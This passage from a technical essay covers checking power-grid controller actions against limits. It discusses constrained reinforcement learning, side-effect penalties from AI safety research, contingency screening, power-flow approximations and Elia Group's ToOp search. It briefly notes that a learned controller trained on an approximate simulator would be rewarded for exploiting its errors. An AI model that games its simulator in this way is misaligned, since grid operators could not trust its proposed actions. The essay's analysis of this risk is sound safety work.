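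A reward for survival produces survival, as expected. The results also depended on which actions the controller could use. The full set has 405 actions, and removing duplicates leaves 203. A further filter, called N-1 reduction, leaves 82. Despite its name, the filter runs no power flow. It requires every busbar in use to have at least two lines, so that losing one line cannot cut off whatever else is attached to the busbar. Zetto and colleagues got their best results with the 203 actions and concluded that heavier pruning removes unusual configurations that the controller sometimes needs to relieve congestion.

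That is true for survival. But they describe no opponent that cuts lines, and without one a fragile configuration scores as well as a robust one. The filter can then only hurt the controller's performance. Tests with and without attacks support this reading. Van der Sar and colleagues tried a set of nine actions that earlier researchers had selected for robustness. It was the worst of four sets without attacks, with 56.23% survival for the PPO agent, but the best under attack by a fraction of a percentage point.

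Survival is a better guide to ordinary overloads. In the same experiments, the search that survived every attack-free scenario had an overload in 0.014% of steps, or about one step in 28 days. Overloaded lines trip and tripped lines lead to collapse, so a controller that lasts the month has mostly had to avoid overloads. Survival does not measure how close the grid came to a collapse that a different outage, or a limit missing from the simulator, would have caused.

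### Limits on averages

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to build the limits into training. Alongside the reward, the designers define a cost, such as 1 for each overloaded line at each step, and a threshold τ that the expected total cost may not exceed. If J is the expected total reward and C the expected total cost, the problem is

maximise J subject to C ≤ τ

The usual method turns this into a single quantity to maximise,

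J − λ(C − τ)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty that the training algorithm adjusts as it goes. While the average cost is above the threshold, λ rises and breaches become more expensive. Once the cost falls below it, λ can come down again. This is a real improvement on a fixed penalty, because engineers can say how much overloading they will accept and need not guess a price that produces it.

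But C is an average over episodes, so a threshold of one overloaded step per episode allows a policy that has none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next, which is enough to bring down the grid. The constraint applies to the policy as a whole, and the algorithm does not check each action before it goes to the breakers.

Setting τ to zero limits every action only in theory. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if breaches have no chance of happening. In practice, the algorithm estimates this average from a sample. If a policy causes a breach in one episode out of 10,000, a batch of 100 episodes will contain no breaches 99% of the time, and λ will then not rise.

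Marchesini and colleagues use both kinds of threshold. One constraint has a threshold of zero and forbids unmet demand and splitting the grid into islands. The other allows a limited total of overloads and the line trips they cause. They acknowledge that limits at every instant describe a power grid better, but say they chose cumulative limits to suit popular algorithms.

Marchesini and colleagues found that ordinary PPO, with a choice of 50 actions, kept the 14-substation grid running for 74% of a month. A rule that made it wait until some line passed 95% of its limit raised this to 99%. The version with Lagrange multipliers controlled the grid poorly and broke the overload limits more severely than the unconstrained agents. The researchers suspect that the constraints made it hard for the algorithm to learn anything useful. They tested one constrained algorithm on their smallest grid with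 48 hours of computing, so better methods may well do better. They did not include N-1 security among the constraints but leave it to future work, and they recommend checking failures exhaustively instead of relying on a random opponent.

### Penalties for side effects in general

AI safety researchers have studied a broader version of this problem, in which nobody has listed what the controller should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Its designers rewarded it for moving the box but did not account for the vase. Since designers cannot list everything a robot should leave undisturbed, the paper suggests penalising an agent's impact on its surroundings in general.

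The difficulty is to define impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It compares the current state s with a baseline b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average, over all possible states x, of

max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

where R(s, x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is large. Moving the vase costs little, because the agent can put it back.

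Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2020), replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals and penalise an action a in proportion to the average of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. In small simulated worlds even randomly generated goals were enough to prevent many side effects. The agent does not need to know what a vase is worth if breaking it changes what the agent could do later.

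Side effects are easier to check for on a power grid than in the vase example, because most of the things to protect are already listed with numerical limits. A screen can compare a predicted current with its limit without a general theory of impact. But the list can be wrong, as it was for E.ON Netz's dispatchers in 2006, and the comparison is reliable only if the prediction is accurate.

Doing nothing is also an awkward baseline for a corrective action. If a line is about to trip and start a cascade, a successful action leads to a very different future than doing nothing would. Attainable utility preservation would penalise this difference because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it works better in this case. But both methods enter the reward as penalties, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh them, just as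 it outweighed the €100 million.

Unlike a list of limits, the general methods can count lost options. A penalty for making low-voltage states harder to reach could, in principle, have reflected the margin that the Spanish operators' measures used up in 2025. Calculating such a penalty for a real grid is hard, however, because the number of states is astronomical.

### What reward is good for

Reward is still useful for finding corrective actions, because a screen can only accept or reject what something else proposes. If none of the proposed actions would work, the screen cannot stop the grid from collapsing. Good proposals can be hard to find, especially when a problem takes several steps to solve and the first step looks useless by itself.

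Dwivedi and colleagues provide an example on a 36-substation grid. With no intervention, the grid ran for an average of 4,734 out of 8,062 steps. Reconnecting lines whenever possible, the natural response, added only ten steps. An agent that learned when to disconnect lines lasted 5,929 steps. When the researchers used approximate flow calculations to steer its exploration towards removals that relieved the most heavily loaded line, it lasted 6,657 steps, and over 90% of its decisions were line removals. Few people would have proposed this strategy, but the agent's proposals need checking because every line removed is one fewer to fall back on, and survival time does not directly measure that loss.

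*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review of the 2020 contest, concluded that the entries could extend knowledge of a grid's flexibility beyond human capability. According to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), four of the top five entries in each track combined machine learning with simulation, and the organisers stressed the ability to plan sequences of actions.

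It is less clear how much learning contributes. On a 118-substation grid, *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports a contest score of 37.91 for a search that simulates single actions and picks the best, and 37.13 for a learned agent. An agent that combined learning with a search for robust target topologies, which can take several actions to reach, scored 41.26. This lead is modest, because scores varied by three or four points between runs. Zetto and colleagues found that their tree search did almost as well without guidance from the neural network, and they suggest that search and physical rules of thumb may contribute more to intelligent grid control than the learned policy does.

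The clearest advantage of a learned policy is speed. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests on the 14-substation grid, the search that simulated every action took about 370 milliseconds per decision, while the PPO agent took about 2 milliseconds. The search kept the grid running more often, but its computing time grows with the number of actions, which exceeds 70,000 on the 118-substation grid. A trained policy can still propose an action almost immediately on that grid, leaving nearly all of the five-minute step for checking it.

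## Checking one action against every limit

A screen can check a single proposed action in seven steps:

1. Take the current state of the grid: generation, demand and switch positions.
2. Apply the proposed action to a copy of the model.
3. Solve the power flow.
4. Compare every line loading, voltage and other quantity with its limit, and record each violation.
5. Remove one element that might credibly fail, solve the power flow again and record the violations. Put the element back and do the same for the next one, until the list of failures runs out.
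6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the grid without the action.
7. Compare the two sets of violations, and accept or reject the action.

Simulating the failures takes most of the time needed to check an action. Westerbeck and colleagues tested their search on two European grids, the larger of which has 1,526 lines and transformers and a list of 752 possible failures. Checking one action on that grid takes 753 power flows and produces over 1.1 million loadings to compare with limits, so engineers often start with faster approximate models.

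### Which failures and which limits

The North American standard, NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in effect since April 2024, requires the list of failures to include the loss of any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer or shunt device, and of one pole of a direct-current link. The European rules, in the *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, also cover "exceptional" failures, which take out several elements through a common cause. Operators must test these when weather, location or ageing equipment makes them more likely, or when the consequences would be unacceptable. One example is a protection scheme disconnecting several elements at once, as the El Centro scheme did in 2011. Another is a group of generators disconnecting together because voltage drops,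 although those that disconnected in Spain in 2025 did so because voltage rose.

Operators can run the separate short-circuit and stability studies in advance and convert the results into limits that a power flow can check. For example, they may find that a group of lines can carry only a certain current before generators risk falling out of step, and use that current as the limit. Westerbeck and colleagues leave short-circuit and stability checks to human operators because running them on every proposal would take too long.

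The limits must also match the protection equipment's settings. NERC requires that voltage limits be no lower than the settings at which relays start disconnecting customers, and that each grid operator use the same equipment ratings as the coordinator that oversees it. E.ON Netz and RWE did not use the same ratings for their shared line in 2006.

### Three paths from A to B

In a small example, generators at A send 300 MW to customers at B over three paths with equal reactance, the part of a line's impedance that determines how power divides. Two paths are single lines, L1 and L2. The third passes through a substation at C and consists of two lines in series, L3 and L4, each with half the reactance of L1. Each path carries 100 MW, which overloads L4.

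| Line | Route | Limit | Flow | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A to B | 160 MW | 100 MW | 63% |
| L2 | A to B | 140 MW | 100 MW | 71% |
| L3 | A to C | 160 MW | 100 MW | 63% |
| L4 | C to B | 95 MW | 100 MW | 105% |

A controller might propose opening L4, or it might propose redispatch that moves generation from A to B or C.

### Calculating the flows

DC power flow is simple enough to do by hand here. Besides ignoring losses and treating voltages as nominal, it assumes that the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly, as Titz, Witthaut and colleagues explain in *Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (2025). A voltage angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one place runs ahead of the voltage elsewhere. Under these assumptions, and in suitably scaled units,

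f_ℓ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x_ℓ

where f_ℓ is the flow on line ℓ from node i to node j, θᵢ and θⱼ are the voltage angles at its ends, and x_ℓ is its reactance. At each node, generation minus demand must equal the total flow leaving on the lines. Together these equations determine every angle and so every flow.

Because the equations are linear, engineers can solve them once and reuse the answer as a table of power transfer distribution factors (PTDFs). PTDF(ℓ, n) is the change in the flow on line ℓ when 1 MW more enters the grid at node n and leaves at a fixed reference node. If ΔPₙ is the change in generation minus demand at node n, the flow on line ℓ changes by

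Δf_ℓ = Σₙ PTDF(ℓ, n) × ΔPₙ

where Σₙ means adding up over all nodes. With B as the reference node, the factors for the example are:

| Line | 1 MW enters at A | 1 MW enters at C |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| L2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| L3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| L4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The minus sign means power entering at C flows backwards along L3, towards A. Moving 20 MW of generation from A to B changes the flow on L4 by −20 × 1/3, a reduction of 6.7 MW. Moving the same 20 MW from A to C changes it by −20 × 1/3 + 20 × 2/3, an increase of 6.7 MW. The second action makes the overload worse, as joining the busbars at Landesbergen did in 2006.

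Line outage distribution factors (LODFs) do the same job for a lost line. LODF(ℓ, k) is the share of line k's flow that moves to line ℓ when k goes out of service. Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization*, calculate it from the PTDFs. For a line k that runs from node i to node j,

LODF(ℓ, k) = [PTDF(ℓ, i) − PTDF(ℓ, j)] / [1 − (PTDF(k, i) − PTDF(k, j))]

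and the new flow on line ℓ is

f_ℓ + LODF(ℓ, k) × f_k

The numerator is the share of power sent from i to j that line ℓ would carry if line k were still in service. Line k would carry some of that power itself, so dividing by the denominator raises the other lines' shares to cover its part. If L1 fails, the factor for L4 is (1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2, and the flow on L4 rises from 100 MW to 150 MW. If the denominator is zero, the power has no other route, and losing line k splits the network.

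The same formula gives the flows after a controller opens a line on purpose, but the check must also show that the remaining grid can withstand a further failure. The original factors no longer apply to that grid. If the controller opens L4 and then L1 fails, adding the two original effects on L2 gives 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 MW, but L2 is the only path left and has to carry all 300 MW.

Titz and colleagues note that the DC approximation is valid when voltages are near their set values and the grid is only moderately loaded. A grid that needs corrective action may not meet either condition. After the controller moves 20 MW from A to B, L4 carries 93.3 MW and its DC loading is 98%. If the voltage there is 3% below nominal, carrying the same power takes 3% more current, and the true loading is 101%.

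ACER's *Decision 33/2020 on Core ROSC* (2020), which sets rules for coordinating remedial actions across much of central Europe, therefore requires AC power flow. It allows a DC calculation as a fallback when the AC calculation finds no solution for a failure. This fallback is risky for a screen because the missing solution may be a purely numerical problem, or it may mean that the grid has no workable state after that failure, and the DC equations can give normal-looking flows even then. A cautious screen would treat such a case as a violation until someone has explained it.

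### The results for four actions

For each action, the table gives the highest loading on any line, first with all other lines in service and then after the worst single line failure. A loading of exactly 100% is within the limit.

| Action | Highest loading now | Highest loading after one line fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | L4, 105% | L4, 158% |
| Open L4 | L2, 107% | L2, 214% |
| Move 20 MW from A to C | L4, 112% | L4, 163% |
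| Move 20 MW from A to B | L4, 98% | L4, 147% |
| Move 110 MW from A to B | L4, 67% | L4, 100% |

Opening L4 immediately overloads L2, because L1 and L2 then carry 150 MW each and L2's limit is 140 MW. Moving 20 MW to B keeps the lines within their limits at first, but it fails when the screen simulates the loss of L1 or L2, which would put 140 MW on L4, above its 95 MW limit. The smallest shift to B that passes both tests is 110 MW. It leaves 190 MW flowing from A, so if one of the three paths fails, the other two carry 95 MW each.

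The table covers only line failures. Suppose one power station at B supplies the whole extra 110 MW and then fails, and generators at A make up the loss. The transfer returns to 300 MW and L4 to 105%. The action can withstand generator failures too only if no single station at B is producing more than 95 MW. A screen can find this problem only if its list includes generators.

### What counts as acceptable

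On a healthy grid the screen can require that an action leave no violations at all. But a corrective action starts from a grid that is already in violation, and there may be no action that fixes everything. Let vⱼ(a) be the size of violation j after action a, and vⱼ(∅) its size if the controller does nothing. Each j is a particular line in a particular situation, such as L4 after the loss of L1, and v is zero if the line is within its limit. Three rules are possible:

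- No violations: vⱼ(a) = 0 for every j.
- Nothing new: vⱼ(a) = 0 for every j where vⱼ(∅) = 0.
- Nothing worse: vⱼ(a) ≤ vⱼ(∅) for every j.

| Action | No violations | Nothing new | Nothing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open L4 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Move 20 MW from A to C | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Move 20 MW from A to B | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Move 110 MW from A to B | Accept | Accept | Accept |

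"Nothing new" is too weak on its own because it lets a controller worsen the overload it is meant to fix. "No violations" can be too strict. If the power stations at B have only 60 MW to spare, it rejects every shift to B that they can supply, so L4 stays overloaded, even though moving just 20 MW would help both now and after any line failure.

"Nothing worse" is the best of the three for an emergency, but it accepts actions that achieve nothing, so the screen should also require the original problem to shrink. The rule also rejects any action that removes a large overload but causes a tiny one elsewhere. The open-source grid software PowSyBl can allow such actions. Its basic rule is that the margin on a monitored line, meaning its limit minus its flow, must stay positive or above its initial value. PowSyBl's *Modelling MNECs and their virtual cost* describes a setting that lets the user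 permit a certain decrease in the margin. The user should choose this amount carefully, because in the example a permitted decrease of 10 MW would be enough to let through the harmful shift from A to C.

Westerbeck and colleagues score each action in their search with a weighted total, where lower is better. They add up the worst overload on each line after any failure, in megawatts, then add 200 for each line that is overloaded now and 50 for each that some failure would overload. In the example, doing nothing scores 365, opening L4 scores 600 and moving 20 MW to B scores 95. A total like this can hide a side effect, since 100 MW of relief on one line outweighs a new 30 MW overload that a failure would cause on another. That is reasonable for their purpose, because human planners review the proposals and use redispatch to clear any remaining overloads, but it would be a poor rule for a controller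 that operates breakers directly.

European rules apply both "nothing new" and "nothing worse". Under ACER's 2020 decision, remedial actions must not create additional violations on any line the region monitors. They also must not worsen existing violations on "scanned elements", which the region monitors only for side effects. But each scanned element gets an extra margin added to its normal limit, and if it often blocks useful actions, its owner has to try to make it less restrictive, for example by increasing that margin. If the optimisation finds no solution, it may relax its objectives, starting with the number of actions, then their cost and finally security. In March 2026 the grid operators were still assessing how to implement the scheme in a newly enlarged region, according to the slides for *Core/CE CG & IN STK Forum* (2026).

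All of these comparisons depend on what would happen if the controller did nothing. Under ACER's 2019 methodology, operators judge a recommended action by "taking into account the violations from not activating" it. In the example, doing nothing leaves L4 at 105% and L2 at 71%, so opening L4 is worse. But if L4's relay is about to trip the line, doing nothing will soon produce the same flows as opening it. A screen that compares only the present state with the state after the action would not detect that.

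### Limits that apply for a few minutes

A line can tolerate a small overload for a while, so ACER distinguishes a permanent limit, the load that equipment can carry indefinitely, from a temporary limit, the load it can carry for a set period. NERC calls these normal and emergency ratings. In Australia, the short-time ratings that the market operator AEMO applies after a failure generally last at least 15 minutes, according to its *Rating Application Levels*.

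Temporary limits can make an existing overload acceptable for a short time. NERC allows a flow above the normal rating if operators could bring it back down within the time the emergency rating allows. If L4 has a 15-minute rating of 115 MW, its present flow of 100 MW is acceptable as long as a remedy is ready and takes less than 15 minutes.

The check can also use the higher limit for the period just after a failure. *A Novel Approach for Solving Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2023) divides the problem into one state before the failure and two after it. In simplified form, the conditions on each line are

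f₀(u₀) ≤ F_long before the failure

f_c(u₀) ≤ F_short just after failure c

f_c(u_c) ≤ F_long once operators have responded

where f is the flow, F_long and F_short are the long-term and short-term limits, u₀ is the setting of the generators and switches before the failure, and u_c is their setting after the response. A further condition, |u_c − u₀| ≤ Δu_c, limits how much operators can change in the time available.

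With the 115 MW rating on L4, the controller needs to move 70 MW to B in advance instead of 110 MW. That leaves 230 MW flowing from A. If L1 fails, L4 carries 115 MW, and operators then have 15 minutes to move another 40 MW.

### Counting on a later action

Moving 110 MW in advance gives preventive security, because the grid stays within its permanent limits after any single line failure without anyone acting. Moving 70 MW in advance gives corrective security, because the grid is safe only if operators take the second step after the failure. ACER calls this second step a curative action, and allows operators to count on it if the grid stays within the temporary limit until the step is complete and within the permanent limit afterwards.

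Operators rely on corrective actions mainly because they cost less than preventive ones. *An Online Optimization Algorithm for Alleviating Contingencies in Transmission Networks* (2017) describes a growing shift to corrective operation because preventive measures are expensive. The operator pays for preventive redispatch every hour, whether or not anything fails. A corrective action can be free. In a small network described in *An Accelerated-Decomposition Approach for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment with Corrective Network Reconfiguration* (2019), losing one line overloads another, and opening a third line removes the overload.

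However, a plan that relies on a later action works only if that action does. In the example, if L1 fails and the extra 40 MW does not arrive, L4 trips. L2 then has to carry 230 MW (164% of its limit) and also trips, so B loses its whole supply from A. The 15 minutes may also be too short. E.ON Netz needed at least that long to arrange redispatch in 2006, and the operators in California in 2011 had far less time to relieve Path 44 than they believed.

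Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2016), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, propose including this risk in the calculation. They give each failure c a probability π_c, and each possible outcome b of the corrective action a probability π_b. The expected harm is

Σ_c π_c × Σ_b π_b × s(c, b)

where s(c, b) is the cost to customers if failure c happens and the corrective action has outcome b. In their simplified model the action either works or fails completely. If it fails after a line outage, they remove every overloaded line and calculate how much demand must be cut. Operators would then minimise the sum of their own costs and the expected harm, while keeping the probability of a very severe outcome below a chosen level.

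Suppose redispatch costs €100 per megawatt-hour, so that holding back the 40 MW saves €4,000 an hour. Suppose also that L1 or L2 fails once in 10,000 hours, and that the later redispatch fails one time in 50. The plan then leads to a blackout about once in 500,000 hours, or 57 years, and it pays off unless the blackout costs more than €2 billion. Losing 230 MW at B for a few hours would cost far less than that, but the cost of a cascade through the rest of the country might approach or exceed that figure.

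The figure of one in 50 is the weak point, because operators seldom have good data on how often corrective actions fail. Karangelos and colleagues list data quality among the reasons neither grid operators nor regulators had adopted any of the probabilistic methods researchers had proposed since the 1970s.

An action taken now can also use up capacity that a later one needs. *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (She, 2026) models the set of corrective actions available after a failure as a function of the decisions made before it. If the power stations at B have 100 MW to spare, moving 70 MW now leaves 30 MW for a second step that requires 40 MW. The screen would have to reject the plan, even though either step would be possible by itself.

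A plan for corrective security may depend on what a learned controller will propose after the failure. The screen can test this by running the controller on each simulated post-failure state and checking the action it proposes. A controller that takes 2 milliseconds per decision could produce proposals for all 752 failures on the larger European grid in about 1.5 seconds, though checking them would take longer. Without this test, the screen should rely only on corrective actions that engineers have worked out in advance, or require preventive security despite its higher cost.

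## Screening many actions quickly with approximate models

The larger of the two European grids on which Westerbeck and colleagues tested their search has 168,596 possible rearrangements at 67 substations. Checking one of them takes 753 power flows. An action that will stay in place all day should also work in every hour, with different wind, sun and demand, which multiplies the work by 24:

168,596 × 753 × 24 ≈ 3 billion power flows

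Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* that a fast conventional program on 80 processor cores needs about 0.126 milliseconds per AC power flow on a grid of 2,869 nodes. At that rate, the 3 billion power flows would take about four and a half days. Planners have at most 45 minutes, and Westerbeck and colleagues allow their software only 15 so that people have time to review its proposals. The 3 billion also covers only one rearrangement at a time. Combining three rearrangements with two line disconnections gives more than 10¹⁹ candidates, far too many for any method to test one by one.

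Engineers use a fast approximate model to test many actions and discard most of them, then check the rest with a slower, more accurate model. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, calls DC calculation followed by AC validation a mature method for relieving thermal overloads and found it available from every vendor it studied. But it found no product that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale.

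### Correcting a solution instead of starting again

Most of the 3 billion power flows are nearly the same calculation. Opening a line changes the equations only at the line's two ends, so a program can update an existing solution. A linear power flow has the form Mx = p, where p lists generation minus demand at each node, x holds the unknown voltage angles (and voltage magnitudes, in models that include them), and the matrix M describes how the nodes connect. Most of the computation goes into inverting M or an equivalent step.

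A switching action replaces M with M + SR, where S has only k columns and R only k rows. The number k, called the rank of the change, is 1 for opening a line in the DC model and at most 3 in the voltage-sensitive model of Titz and colleagues. The Woodbury identity then gives the new inverse:

(M + SR)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹S (I + RM⁻¹S)⁻¹ RM⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The program already has M⁻¹, so the only new matrix to invert is I + RM⁻¹S, which has k rows and k columns however large the grid is. For one line in the DC model it is a single number, the denominator in the formula for line outage distribution factors.

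Engineers call this a low-rank update, and they can apply several in a row. That solves a problem from the three-path example, where opening L4 made the original distribution factors invalid. When line k opens, the updated factors are

PTDF′(ℓ, n) = PTDF(ℓ, n) + LODF(ℓ, k) × PTDF(k, n)

With L4 open, the factor on L1 for power entering at A becomes 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, and the factor on L2 is the same. If L1 then fails, all 150 MW of its flow shifts to L2 under the new factors, for the correct total of 300 MW. Adding the original effects gave 200 MW.

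Splitting a busbar is harder because it turns one node into two, so M grows. Researchers worked out the equivalent update for the DC model only recently.

### Speed and error

Graphics processors (GPUs) suit low-rank updates because these repeat the same few matrix multiplications for every action and failure. With eight GPUs, the 2025 solver by Westerbeck and colleagues calculated 3.8 billion DC power flows a second on a 2,000-node test grid. On a 14,454-node grid that Elia Group uses in its operations, it calculated 371 million a second, compared with about 2,000 for pandapower, a general-purpose open-source program, on 96 processor cores.

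Much of that gain comes from the mathematics. A version of the method for ordinary processors reached 790,000 a second on the same 96 cores, about 400 times pandapower's rate. The eight GPUs made it about 470 times faster again. The benchmark was also favourable, because it tried 100 placements of generators and loads for each arrangement of lines. Moving a generator from one busbar to another leaves the distribution factors unchanged, so those extra cases need little computation.

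The flows can differ from full AC results by up to 10%. This error comes from the DC approximation, not the low-rank updates, because the results matched an ordinary DC calculation to about one part in a million.

Titz and colleagues reduce that error by starting from a full AC solution of the present grid and using a linear approximation only for the changes, which keeps voltage, reactive power and losses in the model. Their method ran 3.1 million power flows a second on one GPU for a grid of 2,224 nodes, and 1.5 million for one of 2,869 nodes. In a small example, opening the coupler between two busbars lowered the voltage at one of them from 225 kV to 198 kV, and the method predicted 201 kV. If the lower limit were 200 kV, a screen using this prediction would accept a harmful action. Titz and colleagues say the errors seem largest when voltages are outside their limits. The method usually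 still detects the violation but gets its size wrong.

Hunkemöller and colleagues applied low-rank updates to the full AC equations. These equations are nonlinear, so a program has to approach the solution in steps, with a different matrix at each step. Their program inverts only one matrix, for the grid with nothing out of service, and reuses it for every failure. It uses the Woodbury identity to account for the missing line and an inner series of corrections to account for the changed voltages and angles. On the 2,869-node grid, the faster of two versions solved only about 90% of the failures, and the slower one about 99%.

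The unsolved 10% probably include some of the most severe failures, because the faster version breaks down when a failure moves the grid far from its starting state. A screen should send unsolved cases to a slower solver and never count them as passes.

| Method | Power flows per second | Time for 3 billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, eight GPUs | 371 million | 8 seconds | No voltages; flow errors up to 10% |
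| Voltage-sensitive linear, one GPU | 1.5 million | 34 minutes | Least accurate outside voltage limits |
| AC, one GPU, faster version | 6,500 | 5.5 days | About 10% of failures unsolved |
| AC, one GPU, slower version | 2,900 | 12 days | About 1% of failures unsolved |
| AC, 80 processor cores | 7,900 | 4.4 days | Speed |

The DC figure is for Elia Group's grid and the others are for the 2,869-node grid, so only the large differences are meaningful. For AC power flow, one GPU is roughly as fast as 80 processor cores. That is useful, but screening still needs a faster first stage.

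### ToOp, a screen on trial

Elia Group built its topology search, ToOp, around the DC solver. The software consists of an importer, a DC optimiser and an AC validator. Elia Group publishes the code, and planners at two European grid operators are trying it out.

The importer reads the grid model and lists the actions that the search may use. It takes seven minutes, half of the total running time. It leaves out any action that would cut off part of the network, either immediately or after a listed failure, and any arrangement that the real switches cannot produce. For simplicity, it lets a substation split into at most two parts. If a substation has more than about 8 million arrangements, the importer keeps a random sample of them.

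The DC optimiser uses an evolutionary search. It starts from the present topology, makes random changes or combines parts of two earlier candidates, and scores each result with the weighted total of overloads described in the previous section. It groups candidates by how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many elements they move between busbars. The search keeps the best candidates for each of the 552 combinations of these counts, so planners can see simple proposals as well as elaborate ones. In three minutes it scored 768,064 topologies on the larger grid, or about 4,300 a second. This is well below the "tens of thousands" mentioned in the paper's introduction, but the best score had stopped improving after about a quarter of the time.

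The AC validator has five minutes, which is not enough to check every promising candidate topology. It skips candidates that closely resemble one it has already checked, those that need more switching than another candidate but have no better DC score, and those that barely improve on the present grid. For each remaining candidate, it first simulates only the 20 failures that looked worst in the DC calculation, and discards the candidate if the overloads are worse than before or the equations converge poorly. It then checks the candidates that pass against the full list of failures.

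Checking the worst failures first is sensible because it can rule out a topology early. The overload total counts the worst overload on each line, so testing more failures cannot lower it. If a topology's total is already above the original grid's after 20 failures, it will still be above it after the full check. However, checking 20 failures took almost as long as checking the full list, because the software could not spread so few cases efficiently over its processors.

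On the smaller grid, only 16.9% of the candidates from the DC stage passed AC validation. A quarter failed because the overload total had not fallen or the number of overloaded lines had risen, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement in both. Many others failed because the AC equations did not converge. Westerbeck and colleagues suspect that voltage collapse caused many of these failures, but a poor starting guess or faulty data can also prevent convergence, and they did not separate the causes. Some of the rejected topologies may therefore have been workable.

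The search picks the topologies with the best DC scores from half a million, so it probably favours those whose DC errors make them look better than they are. The low pass rate therefore does not mean that the DC model is wrong five times out of six. A learned controller trained on a DC simulator would be open to the same bias, because training would reward it for exploiting the simulator's errors.

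The best topologies that passed cut the total overload from 1,269 MW to 160 MW on the larger grid and from 2,637 MW to 905 MW on the smaller one. Each result comes from a single moment on one past day, and Westerbeck and colleagues warn that other moments give very different results.

### What ToOp does about busbars, and what it leaves to people

If a busbar fails, everything attached to it goes out of service, so a topology that performs well after the loss of any one line may still perform badly after a busbar failure. The operators of the smaller grid wanted a rule that a new topology must not make busbar failures worse. For each candidate topology, ToOp adds up the overloads that busbar failures would cause and subtracts any increase over the original grid's total from the candidate's score.

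This is weaker than the "nothing worse" rule for individual lines, because enough relief elsewhere can outweigh the harm in a weighted total. The operators of the larger grid left busbar failures out of the search. On the smaller grid, where they were included, the search spent most of its time on them and got through only 512,128 topologies in the same three minutes.

Planners still have to study short-circuit currents and dynamic stability themselves where necessary, which is another reason for the 15-minute limit.

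ToOp has no trained policy, but one could replace the evolutionary search as the source of candidates, because the DC and AC stages need only the proposed topology. If the policy proposes a single action, the AC check can begin immediately. The DC stage is useful when the policy ranks hundreds of options, or when the screen has rejected the first choice and alternatives are needed quickly.

### Predicting the result without a power flow

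A learned surrogate is a neural network that predicts the outcome of a simulation without running it. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained one on simulated grids to predict the highest line loading one step, or five minutes, after an action. Their controller acts only when some line's loading passes a threshold. It then gives each available action a a weight proportional to

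exp(−R(a)/τ)

where R(a) is the predicted highest loading, and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the actions with the lowest predictions. Weights of this form are called a Gibbs distribution. The controller keeps the K actions with the lowest predicted loading, combines their weights with the preferences of a separately trained policy, and draws one action from the result.

| Grid | Actions kept | Reward | Decision time |
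|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 64 of 209 | Equal to simulating every action | 0.03 ms, against 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 512 of 66,978 | 94.6% of simulating every action | 0.9 ms, against 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 512 of 73,357 | 62% of a specialised contest agent's | 32 ms, against 81 ms |

With the surrogate, decisions on the middle grid were about 200 times faster and the reward was about 5% lower. On the largest grid, the controller survived an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, compared with 718 for the contest agent and 113 for a PPO agent without the surrogate. The controller trailed the contest agent partly because it takes only one action at a time, although the rules allow several. All these averages come from five test weeks per grid.

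Dogoulis and Cordy report rewards and survival but not how far the surrogate's predictions were from the simulated loadings. The lost 5% could come from good actions that the surrogate discarded or from poor choices among the 512 it kept, and a designer would need to know which. The surrogate also predicts only one number, which doesn't account for further failures or voltages. Like the reward based on the highest loading, this number would favour disconnecting the old line in the example of three parallel lines, which leaves two lines overloaded instead of one. The controller then carries out its choice without first running a power flow. A surrogate like this is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but the actions on the list still need a proper check.

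Other surrogates predict the full state of the grid. In *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, Rahman and Kekatos (2026) trained a network to predict every voltage on a 6,717-node model of the Texas grid, using only cases with all lines in service. To simulate the loss of a line, they left the line in the model and added fictitious power injections at its two ends to cancel its effect. The injections and voltages depend on each other, so the program repeated the prediction until the values settled, which took at most 20 rounds.

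The method was much faster than a full AC solution. It was slower than a DC calculation but gave far more accurate voltages. The mean squared error in voltage stayed below 0.3% for the failures Rahman and Kekatos sampled, about the same as with no line out. But when they put the predicted voltages back into the AC equations, the resulting power injections and other inputs were off by up to 6% on average. When screening actions, the largest error on a line near its limit matters more than the average error.

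Rahman and Kekatos's method also handles only one missing line so far. It could check redispatch against the loss of any single line, since redispatch doesn't change how the grid is connected. If a controller opens a line and must also allow for another failing, it needs a prediction with two lines missing, which they leave to future work.

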